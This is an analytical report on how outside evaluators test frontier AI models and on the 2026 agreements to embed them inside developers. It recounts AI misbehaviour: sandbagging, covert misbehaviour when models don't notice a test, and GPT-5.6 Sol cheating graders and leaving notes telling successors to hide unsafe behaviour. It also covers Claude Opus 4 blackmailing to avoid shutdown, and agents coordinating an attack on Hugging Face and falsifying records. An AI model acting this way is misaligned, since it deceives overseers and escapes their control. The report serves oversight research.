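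Training access had therefore exposed one sandbagger and helped to clear another. It was better for measuring what the models could do, because training on one correct example from the relevant test brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can hack doesn't need to prove that it was hiding the skill. That is harder to prove, since some models that weren't sandbagging also improved after training, including one that gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions.

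The game had a single blue team, and Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees. The red team also trained its models to underperform directly, without reasoning about it, so the chain of thought held no clues. A model that decided for itself to sandbag might be easier to catch because its chain of thought could contain clues, or it might resist retraining in ways that these models did not. Even so, fine-tuning has a better record here than any tool for reading activations, and evaluators could do it at access level AL2, without full white-box access.

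### When the model recognises the test

Neither experiment involved a flaw that depended on the model noticing it was being tested. Evaluation awareness is a further difficulty because it weakens tests based on outputs alone, even when evaluators have plenty of time.

Evaluators using such tests infer that a model which behaves well when tested will behave well in use. The inference holds only if the model treats the two situations alike. Suppose a model takes forbidden shortcuts in 20 per cent of real tasks, but recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly when it does. Evaluators will see shortcuts in only 2 per cent of their tests, and running ten times as many tests will make them more confident in the wrong number. If the model recognises every test, evaluators cannot distinguish it from a model that never takes shortcuts, however many test outputs they examine.

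The chain of thought can help if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment with OpenAI in which researchers edited the reasoning of the company's o3 model. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results are much better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be. They could not have run the experiment with standard black-box access.

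But a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's activations for this and found signs of unwritten awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for awareness in the written reasoning. A later technique, which turns activations into sentences, showed signs of unwritten awareness 16 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports a rate below 1 per cent for real conversations with users who had let the company train on their data. That contrast makes the technique more credible, since a tool that flagged awareness in every conversation could not distinguish tests from real use.

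Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need several things to deal with this problem:

- the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access and versions of the model with fewer safeguards;
- the model's activations, in which they can look for awareness that it doesn't write down;
- the ability to steer the model, which means altering its activations as it runs, so that it is less likely to regard the situation as a test.

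It also recommends that evaluators get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

Steering is the most valuable addition because it tests whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Signs of awareness in the activations don't show this on their own. If an evaluator suppresses the awareness and the model then misbehaves more, the original test may have underestimated the problem. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found some increase in certain kinds of misbehaviour. But steering can also produce bad behaviour of its own, as the false confessions in *AuditBench* show. Evaluators would need a comparison, such as an equally strong but unrelated change to the activations, to check that they hadn't simply damaged the model.

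Apollo Research's business is testing models, so it would benefit from the access it recommends, but much of its evidence comes from developers' own experiments. It goes too far in saying that evaluators must assume a model's awareness of being tested always affects black-box results. If a model recognises 6.5 per cent of tests, most of the other results are still informative. But the detection methods may miss other cases, so no one knows how much to discount the results.

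### METR and GPT-5.6 Sol

Evaluators can have fuller access and still lack a basic measurement, as happened in June 2026 when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release (METR 2026). OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the raw chain of thought, advice on setting up the model as an agent, and answers to questions about risk. This was considerably more than basic black-box access, though METR worked through an interface and did not receive the weights.

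METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model can complete half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it used intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests used to grade its work. The estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating.

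| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures describe the same model and the same attempts. Counting a cheat as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task, although it might have managed honestly, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Although leaving out the cheats seems fairer, it left METR with no data for several long tasks, and long tasks matter most for finding where a capable model starts to fail. This is why the interval in the middle row is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

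Full access to the weights would not have resolved the dispute, which is about how to score a task on which the model cheated. Closing the loopholes and running the tasks again would probably have helped more, but that takes time. Seeing how the model did the tasks was still useful, because an evaluator who saw only which submissions passed would have reported the largest figure, which is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

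METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be sound, but it was not based on METR's own tests. OpenAI also had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, although METR says the company's review did not change any of its conclusions.

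METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly. OpenAI detected this and told METR about it, so METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably detect worse tendencies as well. The argument has some force, but only for tendencies that are equally easy to see. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found the model wrote about being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. It might have been worse at recognising tests, or it might have recognised them without writing that it had. METR observed that the model had substantial awareness of its situation, which makes the first explanation less comforting. METR accepts that a later model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade the monitoring. It says that checking for this would require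 deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which a traditional pre-release evaluation does not include.

### From access to evidence

The Washington research institution Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* in September 2026, after leading companies had promised to let outsiders examine their operations. The paper discusses how to ensure that the results are useful. The argument in its title fits the experiments well. The blue team in the sandbagging game got a correct reading from its probes but set it aside because it had no good way to check the probes. The agent in *AuditBench* had a strong clue about cheating on programming tests but could not interpret it. METR could read the model's reasoning but had no satisfactory way to score cheating.

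The same results show that access matters, because some evidence isn't available from outside. The blue team missed Cedar until it could train the model, and no one could have measured the effect of evaluation awareness on o3 without editing its reasoning. Evaluators with this access still have to design a good test.

Scheming evaluations, which test whether models secretly pursue aims of their own, illustrate the difference. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on a 2025 paper in which UK AISI complained that many of them "lack hypotheses and control conditions". In a well-known Anthropic experiment, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had repeatedly closed off the model's other options. Their result shows that the model can blackmail someone under those conditions, but gives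 little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. More access would allow better comparisons, for example with a checkpoint from before a particular stage of training, but evaluators could still choose not to make them.

How much evidence an evaluator needs also depends on the claim. One good observation can establish that a flaw exists. If records confirm that a model broke out of a secure test once, a thousand uneventful tests don't change that. Short visits can be worthwhile partly for this reason. According to METR, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring during three weeks of work. They didn't need to examine the whole system to show that those weaknesses were real.

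Showing that no flaw exists is much harder, since even a long run of tests can miss a rare failure. After n independent tests without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n (the value of p at which (1 − p)^n equals 5 per cent). After 1,000 clean tests, that limit is about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell tests from real use, which evaluation awareness calls into question.

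Real use is also becoming harder to imitate. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that moving from a single model to a larger system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the results.

Searching for hidden flaws has a similar limit. An evaluator might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden flaw, then audit it and find nothing. If the audit catches 58 per cent of flaws, the success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, the chance of a flaw falls to about 4.5 per cent. If it catches only 22 per cent, the average across tools on the hardest models, the chance falls to about 8 per cent. The evaluator doesn't know which rate applies, because that depends on how well the model hides the flaw. Both rates also overstate what an audit would catch, since the *AuditBench* agent had ten guesses at each model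 and didn't have to say which one was right.

For a clean result to be informative, evaluators therefore need to show that their method would have found a flaw if there had been one. One way would be for the developer to plant flaws in some copies of the model, leave others untouched, and ask the evaluators to identify the altered copies. This would measure both missed flaws and false alarms on the model being evaluated, whereas the published experiments used older open models. It would require the developer's cooperation and fine-tuning on its systems. Planted flaws might be easier to find than natural ones, so a good score would support confidence in the method but would not prove the model safe.

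## What have evaluators learned inside the companies so far?

Between August 2025 and November 2026, METR completed a series of examinations, some jointly with Redwood Research, in which AI developers showed it private evidence. METR worked inside the companies to varying degrees. It reviewed Anthropic's risk reports using documents, calls and a shared chat channel, while its staff worked in OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face breach.

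### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR reads these arguments along with private supporting material and publishes its judgement of them. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) deal with sabotage, meaning autonomous actions by a model that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For instance, a model might poison its successor's training data. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that a model could take over scientific research, especially research on AI.

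| Subject | Dates | Non-public evidence | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | Unredacted report; draft internal review; sample data from alignment tests; evidence behind an earlier capability ruling; written and spoken answers | Agreed that the risk was very low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 12 March 2026 | Five redacted passages; draft internal review; answers to more than two dozen questions | Agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible; found several supporting claims weak |
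| Automated research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | 6 March to 8 May 2026 | Survey questions; internal review; some results from monitoring the pace of research; material from the previous review | Agreed that the risk was very low; found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it |

During the 2025 review, a follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or scheming in its chain of thought. Such penalties can teach a model to stop writing these thoughts down without removing the motive behind them, so people who monitor the chain of thought would see less than they believe. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked further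 and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

METR drew on the private answers when it said that it only "mostly" agreed with one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought the model might have learned to pursue misaligned goals without writing about them. This doubt did not change METR's overall verdict, partly because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. The same doubt would be harder to set aside for a much stronger model.

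METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist and had few ways to check them. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had spoken to only one by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the answers. METR also had no direct way to verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had grown between models. These estimates were among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment.

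Private answers also affected the March 2026 review. Anthropic told METR about flaws in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and said the results probably overstated the model's ability. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of its training tasks for incentives to seek power had failed on 4 per cent of them. Its staff had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. These and other details persuaded METR to downgrade an objection from significant to minor.

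In the third review, METR discovered a mistake in a headline result through correspondence. Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Five employees initially said this was likely or already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and expected Anthropic to correct the report.

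A deeper flaw was that the survey's lowest option was "<50% chance", so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40 per cent and Anthropic would still have counted nobody above the threshold. METR saw the survey questions but only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't rule out that employees had felt some pressure to change their answers.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report, according to METR's summary of the review. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of science. Evidence from public use comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model or start using it internally.

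Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review but approved both. It had also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, which would have made a veto hard to hide. In March, METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November (METR, *Updates*, 2026). A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had become too capable for its best tests.

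### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Someone who reviews a company's risk report starts with the arguments the company chose to make, but METR gathered evidence for its own assessment, with the four companies' participation. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026.

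Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly its AI capabilities were advancing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. After each company had decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits to improve accuracy or add information.

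METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and planned the work so that it could repeat the assessment periodically instead of waiting for a model release. This allowed the assessment to cover internal deployment and account for several models running under the same monitoring system.

METR organised its evidence around means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions agents are capable of, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards. Evaluators can learn something about means and motive by testing a model, but opportunity also depends on the company. For example, an agent with permission to start new processes on an unmonitored server has an opportunity it would lack under close supervision. METR therefore combined its tests with the companies' private information, published research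 and the findings of a METR staff member who had been testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without permission, but probably could not have kept them going against strong security and monitoring. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially in the following months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

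The conclusion is a judgement about what agents could have done. The Decoder reports that METR also documented dozens of incidents of actual agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies. An incident can show that an agent is willing to break a rule, but it is much harder to determine whether the agent could sustain a rogue deployment, and METR had to estimate that.

In a progress report to its supporters, METR (2026) said that the breadth of its analysis and the depth of its access allowed it to reach a conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects needed. Some previous arrangements required METR to submit its reports for company approval, but none of the four companies had the right to approve this one.

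The companies still controlled their own information. METR states at the top of the report that, except where it explicitly notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". This gives readers good reason to think that METR did not hide a fact that would have changed its verdict, but the companies could still have removed a lot. METR acknowledges that they cut a number of interesting supporting details, and that it decided which cuts were important enough to mention. A reader who wanted to know how well a particular company monitored its agents could be missing the most useful detail even though the statement is accurate.

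Until they approved the use of their private information, companies could also leave the exercise without public notice, even after seeing their private reports. A company with poor results would have had the strongest reason to leave, so readers can't treat the four participants as a representative sample. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

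### The Hugging Face investigation

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and eight days later it agreed to an investigation by METR and Redwood. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its offices for two METR researchers and one from Redwood. After they raised questions about the data and reported gaps in it, the company invited them back twice, for two days each time. They published their findings on 26 August.

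The agreement set out seven questions. Investigators would establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they concealed it, and how they worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the design of the cybersecurity test had contributed. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, why safeguards failed and whether OpenAI's repairs would work. It also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July, although agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems after that date.

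OpenAI supplied a record of the messages agents had exchanged and, eventually, about 1,300 transcripts of their work with raw chains of thought. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use these to help explain what the attackers did, but not to determine how many agents saw the same messages and did not join the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, METR tried to identify the agents that had written 100 randomly chosen messages. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

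Testing a finished model could not have replaced these records. The model that contributed most to the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI deactivated it after the attack, so METR couldn't question or rerun it, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't either.

The message records showed that about 1,200 agents had been communicating with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. An evaluator testing one copy of the model at a time would not have seen this.

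METR and Redwood also found from the chains of thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Press accounts had commonly described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A company that only guarded its answer keys more carefully would therefore leave the main motive in place.

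METR estimates that agents had also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The falsifications it found were small and obvious, but it couldn't rule out having missed others. Company records are harder to trust when the systems under investigation can alter them.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the two. The METR and Redwood report focuses on how the agents collaborated, while OpenAI's covers what happened before and after the attack and how the company's monitoring failed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the specific prompt its researchers gave the agents.

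METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI had brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings. The public therefore has an independent account of how the agents behaved, but relies on OpenAI and its chosen advisers to explain why nobody at the company stopped them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. Paraphrases make an agent's motives harder to judge, because readers have to trust METR's interpretation of reasoning that was often difficult to follow.

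### Three weeks with the monitoring systems

METR has also taken part in two short stays focused on the systems companies use to monitor their own agents. In the first, reported in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. An Anthropic employee had proposed the collaboration. METR first published some of the results in the *Frontier Risk Report*, alongside information Anthropic had supplied for that assessment.

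The second was a stay at OpenAI by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood. It ran from 21 July to 11 August 2026 and overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. CNA reports that they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but that OpenAI employees accompanied them on site and they used company devices that never left the premises. Both this stay and the one at Anthropic uncovered previously unknown weaknesses.

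OpenAI received a 61-page report on its monitoring, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. These terms were stricter than those for the Hugging Face investigation, in which METR could state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. METR and Redwood expect later evaluations to be more transparent.

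OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. The summary appeared on 22 October, so it described the system as it had been at least three months earlier.

### What evaluators needed to be inside for

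METR could have obtained much of the evidence from these exercises without anyone visiting a company. It learned about the training pressure on Opus 4 by asking a question. Before the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI sent METR information about internal incidents, including attempts to instruct another copy of a model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR read Anthropic's redacted passages and survey questions as documents.

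The Hugging Face transcripts were documents too. METR's staff worked in OpenAI's offices but had no direct access to its data systems, so they had to request each set of records, much as a remote evaluator would. The visits probably made OpenAI more willing to share raw chains of thought, which contained material it considered too commercially sensitive to publish. They also made it easier to talk to staff, and METR spoke in some depth with nine researchers, who helped it understand how OpenAI had assembled the records. One of them also helped it examine millions of entries outside the main collection. Calls and a secure connection might have achieved the same, though perhaps more slowly.

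The tests of monitoring depended much more on inside access. Evaluators can learn from a document what a monitoring system should catch, but to find out what it misses, they need to study the working system and try to get past it. They could do this remotely if a company gave them a secure connection to its code and systems, so access to the system matters more than being on site. METR and Redwood would need similar access again to confirm OpenAI's repairs.

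Another limitation of evidence supplied on request is that someone has to know it exists. METR tried to address this in its 2025 checklist by asking Anthropic to confirm that it had shared everything its researchers would consider essential. But even an honest company can't disclose a problem it hasn't noticed. Anthropic did not recognise the possible extent of the training pressure until METR asked for details, and OpenAI took a week to discover its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

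An evaluator who could search a company's records freely might find such problems first. These exercises provide little evidence either way, because in most of them METR received what companies agreed to send, and in the monitoring stays it focused on particular systems. The kind of employee-level access that Anthropic pledged in September 2026 would be a better test.

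## What do the 2026 agreements on embedded evaluators allow?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for embedded evaluators in his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic described their access as comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide, the evaluators would observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Reuters reports that Amodei also wanted them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman made a matching pledge for OpenAI the same day, promising "employee-like access". A few days later, OpenAI said assessors, its word for evaluators, should have "editorial independence".

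These phrases leave a lot open. Access to a large company's systems varies widely among its employees, and a new engineer on a consumer product may never see the training data. A developer could also give the evaluator full control over the wording of a report and still withhold the evidence behind it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, covers more companies but commits them to less. NPR reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. This was one of four safety measures on a single page, and the signatories did not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could arguably keep the promise by paying a consulting firm to read its safety policies once a year.

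Neither the pledges nor the Accord is legally binding, although President Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Developers also sign contracts with evaluators, and these contracts are easier to enforce. But the contract language that Reuters saw protects the developer and can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Members of the public are not parties to these contracts, so they usually couldn't sue if a developer gave evaluators less than its chief executive had promised.

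### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter of 18 September. Its signatories welcomed the calls for embedding from Amodei and Altman, and from Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. More than 100 people signed at first, and by mid-October there were over 200, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They set five minimum conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

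1. Evaluators are independent. They keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes a reward depend on their findings.
2. Each developer admits several organisations with expertise in different risks, and lets them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the developer's board. The developer may redact for a limited time, to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
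4. The developer does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on its goodwill.
5. Evaluators have the same relevant systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to relevant staff one to one. The only exceptions protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

The condition on access is much more precise than "employee-like". It applies "for the purposes of their evaluations", so a team that studies biological risk could not use it to demand the company's sales records. The letter therefore allows a narrow assignment, but a developer breaks the condition if it withholds anything relevant that its own staff would have for the same job.

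The signatories want terms like these to become standard and enforceable. They cite the early adoption of AEF-1, the voluntary standard for evaluators, by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, but all three are evaluators. An evaluator can adopt a standard without persuading any developer to meet it, and SecureBio's test of OpenAI's Astra was much shorter than recommended.

Apollo Research's own principles centre on testing a developer's safety claims. On 1 October, Apollo argued that a company can safely continue developing frontier AI only if it can confidently make four claims about subversion, one each about training, testing, internal use and detection.

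Evaluators need different evidence to check each claim. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. To find out whether training encouraged those notes, an evaluator would need to see what the model wrote and how the scoring system rewarded it.

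The claim about internal use is easy to refute but very hard to establish. Suppose a company's staff have used a model in a million sessions, and evaluators read a random 3,000 without finding an attempt at subversion. Even if the evaluators would recognise any attempt they read, as many as 1,000 of the million sessions could still contain one, at 95 per cent confidence.

Testing stated claims makes it harder for a developer to rely on general assurances, and it shows readers what the evaluators checked. But evaluators may miss a danger that no claim covers.

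### The dispute over publication

In early October, developers and evaluators were still arguing about who would control the reports. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, while it kept the right to approve reports by firms new to it. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

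The companies feared that embedded evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. One proposal was for company employees to observe the evaluators at work. This could seriously weaken an evaluation, since an engineer is less likely to admit in front of another employee that colleagues skipped a safety check. A second proposal would have barred evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. METR has since reached agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if either company adopted that rule, it presumably applies to individual staff and not to whole organisations.

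Secrecy is hard to reconcile with publication because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For example, a new training method might make a model more capable while also teaching it to conceal its reasoning. A developer that redacted the method to protect its lead would also remove the explanation for the concealment, even if it did not intend to hide the danger.

Developers can also influence a report without having a veto over it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that, when drafting and editing, they had considered the risk that the report would deter developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A contract that guarantees evaluators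 editorial control would not remove that pressure.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, along with a plan for three tiers of access. According to Reuters, first-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. Third-tier evaluators have similar publication rights, and their access is like an employee's.

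SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Press reports do not give its tier, but Anthropic said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage and had more limited rights. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

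Only METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. This could address a weakness of the earlier exercises, in which METR mostly received only what it asked for, because employees who are free to talk may mention problems METR did not know about. METR had proposed the day before that developers allow private staff interviews, but it is unclear from press accounts whether Anthropic guarantees them.

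Accounts differ on what METR cannot see. Reuters reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, said Anthropic could redact these areas from reports, and narrowed the last to "certain model architecture details". METR can consider architecture details in its verdict even if it can't publish them, but if it can't see them at all, the verdict may miss something important. For example, a design that let a model do more of its reasoning outside the written chain of thought would make monitoring the chain of thought less reliable.

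The Forum's letter allows exceptions for third parties' sensitive data, so the ban on access to customer data is consistent with it. A complete ban on access to information about architecture would conflict with the letter, assuming Anthropic's own risk staff can see that information when they need to.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories. METR can then say what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, without revealing the content. This makes excessive redaction embarrassing for Anthropic. But readers who learn of a dispute can't judge who is right, and press accounts do not mention a neutral party who could settle it.

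### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI named its four assessors a month later. In the announcement, which ITPro quotes, the company offered access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation requires. These include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the staff responsible. The first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use.

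Apollo Research's published terms are the most detailed. Its six people will spend four months testing the four claims about subversion, or about six person-months per claim if they divide their time equally. They can examine relevant code and datasets, query intermediate checkpoints, and study reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. OpenAI will also provide records of training interventions and of behaviour that its monitors flagged. In the first stage, Apollo Research will have access to selected public and unreleased models.

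All this access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable, but an evaluator who hasn't seen a document will find it hard to tell why it was withheld.

Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and can suggest others. If an unauthorised employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) adds that the team must send any follow-up questions about confidential information through the company. These rules would give an employee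 who wanted to report a problem discreetly good reason to hesitate.

What employees say is also hard to publish. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research says it needs either a formal attestation from OpenAI confirming the information or its own independent evidence. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo Research could look for the gap in the logs, if they were within its agreed scope, or ask OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI declined and Apollo Research had no evidence of its own, it could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions, but it could not publish the engineer's account.

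The rule has some justification, since employees can be mistaken and a company may fairly object to seeing office gossip published as a finding. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep out a true statement when no other evidence for it is available.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and another on evaluations, internal deployment and detectability. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including questions that Apollo Research could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also has the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work. It calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

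METR has more freedom to choose its questions. It will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and monitoring records. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities and can change its experiments as it learns more. Its assessment usefully complements Apollo Research's because METR may find problems that none of the four claims covers. However, METR will not learn much about other runs from this assessment. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess the company's monitoring, but they were still discussing the scope in mid-November.

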